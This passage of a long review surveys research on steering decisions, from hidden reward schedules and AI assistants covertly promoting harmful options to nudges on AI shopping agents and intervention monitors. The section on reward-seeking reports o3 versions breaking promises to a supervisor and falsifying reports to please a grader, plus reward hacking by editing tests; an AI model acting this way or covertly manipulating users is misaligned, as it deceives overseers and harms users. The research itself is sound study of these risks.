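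The 65% figure is an estimate from the differences Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report between that schedule and the two versions of RaCaS. The 64% figure comes from *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the winners, which adds that their fixed schedule was not significantly worse than the best one. The organisers' conclusion may hold for the intuitive schedules as a group, but the best of them came very close to the best model.

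RaCaS had more information than the fixed schedules, so its lead over them does not show that intuition beats models either. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, reacting to the agent's choices added 6 percentage points with the same model of learning. RaCaS led the best fixed schedule by about 5 points. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary is a fairer comparison because it also reacted to each person. It relied on a fitted model and reached 70%. The two experiments recruited different people, but they give no sign that either approach is better.

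### Why people stayed with the pattern

The idea for RaCaS came from colleagues who tested early schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. RaCaS therefore has a logic for people to discover. At first, every second choice of the target is rewarded. Later, every third choice is rewarded, then every fourth and every fifth, before the intervals shorten again towards the end. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only once they have gone back to the target. After ten choices in a row without a reward, the schedule becomes easier again.

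RaCaS places rewards on the other option when the pattern leads people to expect a reward on the target, since someone about to confirm a theory is unlikely to switch. It places any remaining rewards for the other option in the last few choices.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cannot say why this works. People may like being able to predict rewards or feeling in control of them, or they may dislike the uncertainty of the other option. The pattern may not be the main cause, because RaCaS also hides rewards, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary does, and that adversary did just as well without a designed pattern. A version of RaCaS that gave rewards equally often but at irregular intervals would help to separate the effect of the pattern from that of hiding rewards, but the competition did not include one.

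The standardised effect of RaCaS was $d=1.16$, compared with the corrected average of 0.04 for choice-architecture nudges. The comparison favours RaCaS because its designers controlled every payment in the task, while most nudges don't change payments.

### What it cost the participants

People who faced RaCaS collected about 25 rewards on average, about three-quarters of them from the target. They therefore found roughly 19 of the 25 rewards available on the target and only 6 or 7 of the 25 available on the other option.

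Whether they lost anything depends on the comparison. They lost nothing compared with randomly scattered rewards, where every choice would have had a one-in-four chance of a reward and people would have expected 25 rewards whatever they did. But under the schedule they faced, anyone who explored could collect more. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time averaged 28 rewards, while everyone else averaged 24.6. Under the other entries, the same two groups averaged 30.6 and 28.6.

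Each reward was worth one cent, so the difference under RaCaS was about 3 cents, on top of a fixed fee of 40 cents. People had little reason to search carefully, and they might explore more if mistakes were expensive. The experiment also lasted only 100 choices, whereas a website can keep adjusting its rewards for years.

### Detecting a hidden schedule

Participants could not see what they had missed, so they had no direct way to tell that someone was steering them. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues proposed looking for evidence of steering in the choices themselves. They fitted a neural network with only four memory units to a record of a person's behaviour, then calculated where that person's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening, for example if the person kept choosing one option and getting nothing.

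This resting point was −0.24 under ordinary schedules and +1.11 under an adversary's schedule. If these numbers are log-odds, as in softmax choice, people normally settle at choosing an unrewarded option about 44% of the time, but about 75% of the time under the adversary. Under the adversary's schedule, they have learned to keep choosing an option after its rewards stop. A similar reversal appeared in a task where people had to press a key or hold back.

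An auditor could use this by computing each user's resting point and flagging those outside the normal range. She would need the platform's records and a sample of people nobody had steered, and a company that manipulates its users has little reason to supply either. An unusual resting point would show only that something had changed how people respond to rewards. A well-designed app that teaches patients to persist with dull exercises might have the same effect.

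George and colleagues found that people's resting points under ordinary conditions predicted how susceptible they were to manipulation, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of people resisted, and they had started out nearly indifferent between the options. An auditor could use resting points to protect vulnerable users before manipulation starts, but a manipulator could use them to choose targets.

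### Assistants with a hidden aim

An AI assistant can steer people by giving reasons, without controlling any rewards. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 233 people. Participants considered either purchases or personal problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again.

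One assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of instruction plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and guilt.

| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the best option | Personal problems: switched to a harmful option | Personal problems: switched to the best option |
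|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The list of tactics made almost no difference to what people chose, so a designer needs no knowledge of psychology to use such an assistant. For purchases, the tactics may have made people more suspicious. Of those who used the assistant with tactics, 28.9% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim. Most people in both groups still called their assistant helpful.

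The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by following bad advice. Every participant also talked to an assistant, so the trial can't separate how much of the difference came from the manipulative assistants doing harm and how much came from the helpful one doing good.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, included a group without advice and paid people according to their decisions. Participants saved part of a regular income in one of two funds that followed the same imaginary index. One fund charged more for each purchase, and the other took a larger share at the end. If $x$ is the amount saved each period, $\beta$ the charge per purchase and $\alpha$ the share taken at the end, the final payout is

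$$(x-\beta)(1-\alpha)\times\text{market growth}.$$

Market growth is the same for both funds, so for a given $x$ one fund pays more whatever the market does. Suppose fund A charges 1 per purchase and 6% at the end, while fund B charges 4 per purchase and 2% at the end. Before growth, someone who saves 100 per period keeps 93.06 with A and 94.08 with B. They should choose B, but someone who saves 50 should choose A, and few people would see this at a glance.

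The share of people who chose the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. A person equally likely to meet either chatbot would therefore be slightly more likely to choose the better fund with no advice.

Human advisers with a commission had less influence than a chatbot presented as the bank's. The chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 9.9 percentage points more than these advisers did when promoting that fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the other. Working financial advisers had an influence closer to the chatbot's, but still smaller. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the chatbot's more persuasive arguments. However, the language model that rated the arguments also wrote the chatbot's side of the conversation, so its ratings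 may be biased towards its own style.

In *The Illusion of Choice*, people made decisions with an AI system that looked up documents before answering. When the researchers planted misleading documents and told the system to slant its presentation of the evidence, people's accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points.

### Where helping ends and manipulation begins

The objection to all this research is that a method for getting around people's biases works for any goal. Yu and Ho's algorithms worked even for simulated designers whose goal was the opposite of the agent's. Sabour and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which they define as transparent guidance through argument, from manipulation, which is covert influence towards a hidden aim and often exploits biases and emotional weaknesses.

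Disclosure alone does not protect people, however. One group in Greubel and colleagues' experiment learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, and it influenced them just as much as a neutral one. Greubel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which labelling products as sponsored did not significantly weaken the influence of a chatbot that promoted them. People who know that an adviser has an interest may still not know which fund is better, and those who can't work it out themselves have to rely on the adviser.

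Not every hidden method is harmful. Lieder and Griffiths' undisclosed pseudo-rewards helped players earn more under the flight game's own rules. RaCaS was also hidden, but it served only the researchers' aim. The important difference is whose goal the intervention served, although concealment makes that harder for the person to check.

Consent can settle the question when people know what they are agreeing to. Someone who asks an app to keep them off social networks has chosen both the goal and the pressure to meet it. The competition's participants agreed to take part in a study, but not to have rewards hidden from them. Present bias makes consent less clear, because a person may ask for a commitment in the morning and resent it in the evening. The designer then has to decide which wish counts.

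Another safeguard is to limit which changes a designer may make, whatever her aim. The competition shows that such limits are hard to write. Designers got people to choose the target more than twice as often as the alternative, even under the seemingly strict and fair rule that both options must carry the same number of rewards. Banning schedules that react to the individual would have reduced the best result only from about 70% to 65%. A rule that people must end up no worse off than under random rewards would have allowed RaCaS. Requiring people to collect equal numbers of rewards from both options would have prevented the hiding, but it would also penalise a designer whose users preferred one option. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues warn that a malicious designer may appear to meet the strictest regulations and still do harm.

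Limits are easier to write when one option is worse by anyone's standards. A regulator could ban banks from promoting the worse of Greubel and colleagues' two funds, because the comparison depends only on the fees and the amount saved. For most decisions, such as whether to spend an evening online, the regulator would first have to know what the person wants, which their behaviour alone may not reveal.

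## Experiments with AI agents

A designer who trains an AI agent can choose its training rewards, and changing those rewards changes the agent itself. A retailer can't do this to a shopper. After training, the designer can only change what the agent sees, offer it something, or suggest an action.

### Training rewards for a limited learner

Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that training an agent on exactly what its designer wants can be a mistake if the agent's computing power or experience is limited. They treated the agent's reward function as a design choice and judged it by how well the resulting behaviour served the designer's goal.

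Suppose a corridor has ten doors, and at each door a learner either goes on or leaves. The designer wants the learner to reach a prize worth 10 at the end. The learner chooses at random until an action brings a reward, and then repeats that action. If the prize is the only reward, the learner needs 1,024 attempts on average to find it. If the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for going through each door, the learner fails once per door on average, so it needs about 11 attempts.

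The extra rewards would not help an agent that already knew the corridor, and they can do harm. If a second corridor had 200 doors and no prize, it would give a total reward of 20, while the first corridor would give 11, including its prize. A learner with enough experience of both would choose the second. The pseudo-rewards described earlier would avoid this problem because they never change which policy is best.

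### Whether trained models pursue reward

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the developers intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking. They distinguish it from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick such as editing the tests. A model can learn such a trick as a habit without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behaviour scores well.

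The two kinds of model are indistinguishable whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. A designer with a similar problem involving a person could vary the payments and see how the person responds. Højmark and colleagues instead varied what the model believed about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was an unreliable way to do this, because models often recognised the test. GPT-5.5, for example, noticed that a conflict between the grader and the user was staged, and sided with the user.

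They therefore trained the beliefs into the model:

1. Write thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbook pages in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. The other party is the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
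3. Give both copies the same tasks, and compare how often each uses a given style.

The comparison needs the second party because, in early trials with only one party, a model that learned of the grader's preference might have assumed that users wanted the same thing and followed that preference for their sake.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, saved at different points in one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more strongly with the grader. The versions differed much less when the conflict was between two other parties.

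They then replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, the scale on which softmax choice responds to incentives. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

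In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model aimed to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one model, up from 33, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

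The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that the public used. If some documents were more convincing than others, that could favour one party over another, but it can't easily explain why the preference for the grader grew between versions. The evidence for newer models is less direct. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward. These findings suggest that newer models keep track of grading, but not that they would put a grader's wishes above their developers'.

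The theory of reward modification assumes an agent that pursues its reward. A reward-seeking model fits this assumption, but this is a problem if the grader makes mistakes. It is also a problem once the model is in use, because there may be no grader to anchor its behaviour.

### Nudges for finished language models

It is hard to offer incentives to a finished model, because it isn't clear what it would accept as one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests satisfying any unintended preferences that require few resources, such as a desire for reward, and ceasing to do so if developers notice dangerous behaviour. The model would then have less to gain from taking power from its developers, and more reason to disclose its preferences. But a model could also keep receiving the incentive by hiding dangerous behaviour from the developers. This is a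 proposal, and most experiments with finished models have studied nudges instead.

Cherep and colleagues gave eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-Mini, the basket game that Callaway and colleagues had used to test computed nudges on people. The models saw the game as a text table and could spend points to reveal numbers before choosing. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini always took the default basket, while people took it 88% of the time. These three models still earned 179.5 points per game, slightly more than people did.

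Suggestions lowered the models' scores more. In some games, a message at the start recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its largest number for free. People chose that basket 37% of the time, and the models between 62% and 99% of the time. GPT-4o earned about 171 points without suggestions, the same as people, but less than 160 with them. When the suggestion came after a first choice, most models still followed it more often than people did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini followed it less than half as often as people. The word "hypersensitive" in the paper's title therefore doesn't describe every model's response to every nudge.

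Cherep and colleagues also changed the prompt, either asking the models to reason step by step or showing them 12 games that people had played. The example games made some models gather information in a more human-like way, but neither change removed the sensitivity to nudges.

The final experiment tested nudges that Callaway and colleagues had computed to account for people's limits. Every player saw six numbers for free. In one condition all six were random, and in another three were chosen using the computed nudge. With the computed nudge, people's earnings rose from 162.7 to 174.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-Mini did at least as well as people in that condition, earning 176.5 and 180.2 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku also improved. GPT-4o kept up with people when the numbers were random but fell significantly behind with the computed nudge. The models' gains don't show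 that they share human limits, since a well-chosen free number helps any player who would otherwise have to pay for it.

Two later studies used shopping tasks instead of games. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between pairs of similar products in an online shop. A line of text under a product's name might call it a best seller or a limited edition. Thirty people made the same kind of choice 50 times each, and the added text shifted their choices by 9.9 percentage points. Price had about as much effect on them, and ratings and the order of the products had less. The models' responses to these four influences were often three to ten times as large, and some exceeded 90 points. However, not all the added lines were nudges in the behavioural economists' sense, since "Buy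 1 Get 1 Free" is a real incentive.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They had 3,600 agents choose one of two products in each of six categories in a simulated grocery shop. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a smaller model from one of the same companies, with reasoning off or set to high. The nudge favoured each product equally often, so an agent that ignored it would choose the favoured product half the time.

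| Nudge | Chose the favoured product, no reasoning | Chose the favoured product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents slightly less likely to accept a default, mainly in the larger models, and slightly more likely to follow other customers, mainly in the smaller ones. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges work but doesn't make agents robust to nudging.

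But the label is also evidence of quality, and the agents knew nothing about the user's tastes, so choosing the product that satisfied the most customers is a sensible policy. Accepting the default is harder to justify, since a product doesn't become better when a shop preselects it, but an agent with no reason to prefer either product loses nothing by doing so. To find out how much harm a nudge can do, researchers would have to test nudges that conflict with what the user asked for. The six models that Halimeh and colleagues tested also don't include the systems that the leading companies released in autumn 2026, so it is unknown whether those are as easy to sway.

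### Pages written for machines

If shopping agents respond to the wording of a page, sellers have a reason to write for them. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh call a change in presentation a "mecha-nudge" if it systematically influences AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. A seller may create one unintentionally, for example by copying a successful competitor.

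Frey and Ethayarajh looked for such changes in six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each listing. They then trained one copy of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict these decisions from the listing's text, and a second copy to predict them without it. The more the text improves the prediction, the more information it contains that a machine can use. Half the listings in the sample were selected and half were not, so the text can provide at most one bit of information per listing.

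Listings from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 contained 0.645 bits, and later listings contained 0.143 bits more. This raised the predictor's typical probability for the actual decision from about 78% to 86%. For human readers, the corresponding change was close to zero. AI-assisted writing does not seem to explain the rise, because rewriting old listings with GPT-5-mini added only 0.019 bits. Drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, showed no change.

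More information makes an agent's decision more predictable, but not necessarily more favourable. The word "junk", for example, makes a rejection easier to predict. The rise therefore doesn't show that sellers have persuaded agents to choose their goods. Among recent listings that the agent would select, one extra bit of information was associated with 15.5% more customer reviews, after adjusting for the seller and the listing's age. This suggests a commercial benefit, but the data are observational, and sellers may have changed their listings for reasons unrelated to AI.

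### Models that learn differently from people

Wording matters most when an agent makes a single choice, but a designer who steers an agent through repeated rewards also has to know how it learns. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each player chose between the same two options 100 times and saw both payoffs after each choice.

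In one task, the safe option always paid 0. The risky one paid 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 10, for an average loss of 0.1. People took the risk 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%, so all of them seemed to give too little weight to the rare loss. After a loss, the models avoided the risky option on the next choice and largely went back to it on the one after. People, by contrast, were most willing to take the risk three choices after a loss, and then grew more cautious, as if another loss were due.

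Across four such tasks, the models chose the option that had just given the higher reward 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and how it received its history. People did so 67% of the time. Listing every past result in each prompt made the models only slightly less likely to choose this way.

The designers of reward schedules for people relied on patterns and preferences that build up over many choices. A model of human learning may therefore not steer these agents, although the averages alone would suggest that it could. For an agent that mostly reacts to the last result, rewarding the target just before the choice that matters might be enough. Nobody has tested this on the two models, and newer ones may make better use of a long history.

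### Recommendations to agents that are still learning

A much simpler learner shows how suggestions can work even when they contain no useful information. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025), in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*, simulated drivers who choose repeatedly among three routes: up, down and a shortcut that crosses between them. If $u$, $d$ and $c$ are the shares of drivers on each route, the travel times are

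$$T_{\text{up}}=1+u+c,\qquad T_{\text{down}}=1+d+c,\qquad T_{\text{cross}}=u+d+2c.$$

When half the drivers go up and half go down, every trip takes 1.5. A single driver who crosses would take only 1, so others follow. If everyone crosses, every trip takes 2, and nobody can do better by switching alone.

Each driver is a Q-learner with a separate set of estimates for every signal it might receive. For example, its estimates may rank the up route as fastest under signal 1 and the crossing route as fastest under signal 2. The recommender has access to all these estimates and sends the signal that leads the driver to take the target route. After each trip, the driver moves its estimate for that signal and route a tenth of the way towards the result. The recommender can therefore also choose signals that cause the driver to underrate crossing.

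With more signals, the recommender is more likely to have one that leads a driver to the desired choice. If each set of estimates independently had a one-in-ten chance of favouring up, at least one signal would produce that choice 27% of the time with three signals and almost always with 93. In simulations with 100 to 900 drivers, well-chosen signals brought traffic close to the best possible pattern when enough signals were available. Random signals led to worse traffic than no signals. Sending a driver the same signal every time has no effect, because the driver then uses only one set of estimates.

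Carissimo and colleagues suspect that recommendations could not steer no-regret learners, although payments can. Their method works because the drivers attach meaning to meaningless signals. It also needs access to every driver's estimates, which a navigation company might have for its own fleet but not for other people's cars.

### Deciding when to intervene

Suggestions can also correct a language-model agent in the middle of a task, but a correction can make a run fail that would have succeeded. Suppose corrections would rescue 30% of the runs that would otherwise fail and ruin 20% of those that would otherwise succeed. If 40% of runs would fail without correction, correcting every run would ruin as many as it rescues. The designer therefore has to estimate how a correction would change the outcome, because a high risk of failure isn't enough to justify one.

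In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,864 runs by two open models from 2026, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks were writing code to operate simulated apps (AppWorld), doing household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld) and shopping online (WebShop). The researchers then went back to every step except the last, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. The message was a reflection by the agent itself, feedback from a critic, a next action suggested by a stronger model, or advice based on notes about past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

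Signs of uncertainty in the agent's output helped predict which runs would fail, but no single sign reliably showed when to intervene. Looking for the agent's first mistake didn't work either, because in runs that a correction could save, that mistake usually came in the last third, while intervening helped most around the middle.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to estimate the value of intervening at step $t$,

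$$V(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score with the message at }t-\text{score without it}\ \big|\ \text{uncertainty signals}\big].$$

The monitor can review a finished run and go back to the step with the highest estimate, or it can watch a run in progress and intervene as soon as an estimate reaches a threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold by capping the share of training runs that succeeded without help in which the monitor would have intervened. With a cap of 10%, the highest estimate exceeds the threshold in only one in ten of those runs. They pick the cap, between 5% and 30%, that gives the best training results. On new tasks, the monitor may intervene in a larger share of successful runs than the cap allows.

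| Task and model | No intervention | Going back after the run | Stepping in during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The scores are percentages of tasks completed, except on WebShop, where they measure how well the purchase matched the request. The average gain is 7.8 points, but much of it comes from the household tasks, and the average on the other two benchmarks is about 3.8 points. Intervening in every run lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points, and removing the cap reduced the monitor's gains in nine of the twelve settings. Some failed runs would have succeeded on a second try without any message. After allowing for this, the monitor still beat five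 earlier methods in ten settings.

The method takes a lot of computation, because someone has to rerun the agent from every step for each new kind of task, agent and message. It also needs the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, so Li and colleagues tested only moderately sized open models. A designer without that access could ask the agent how confident it is, but Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps. A monitor relying on those answers achieved at most about a third of the gain on AppWorld.
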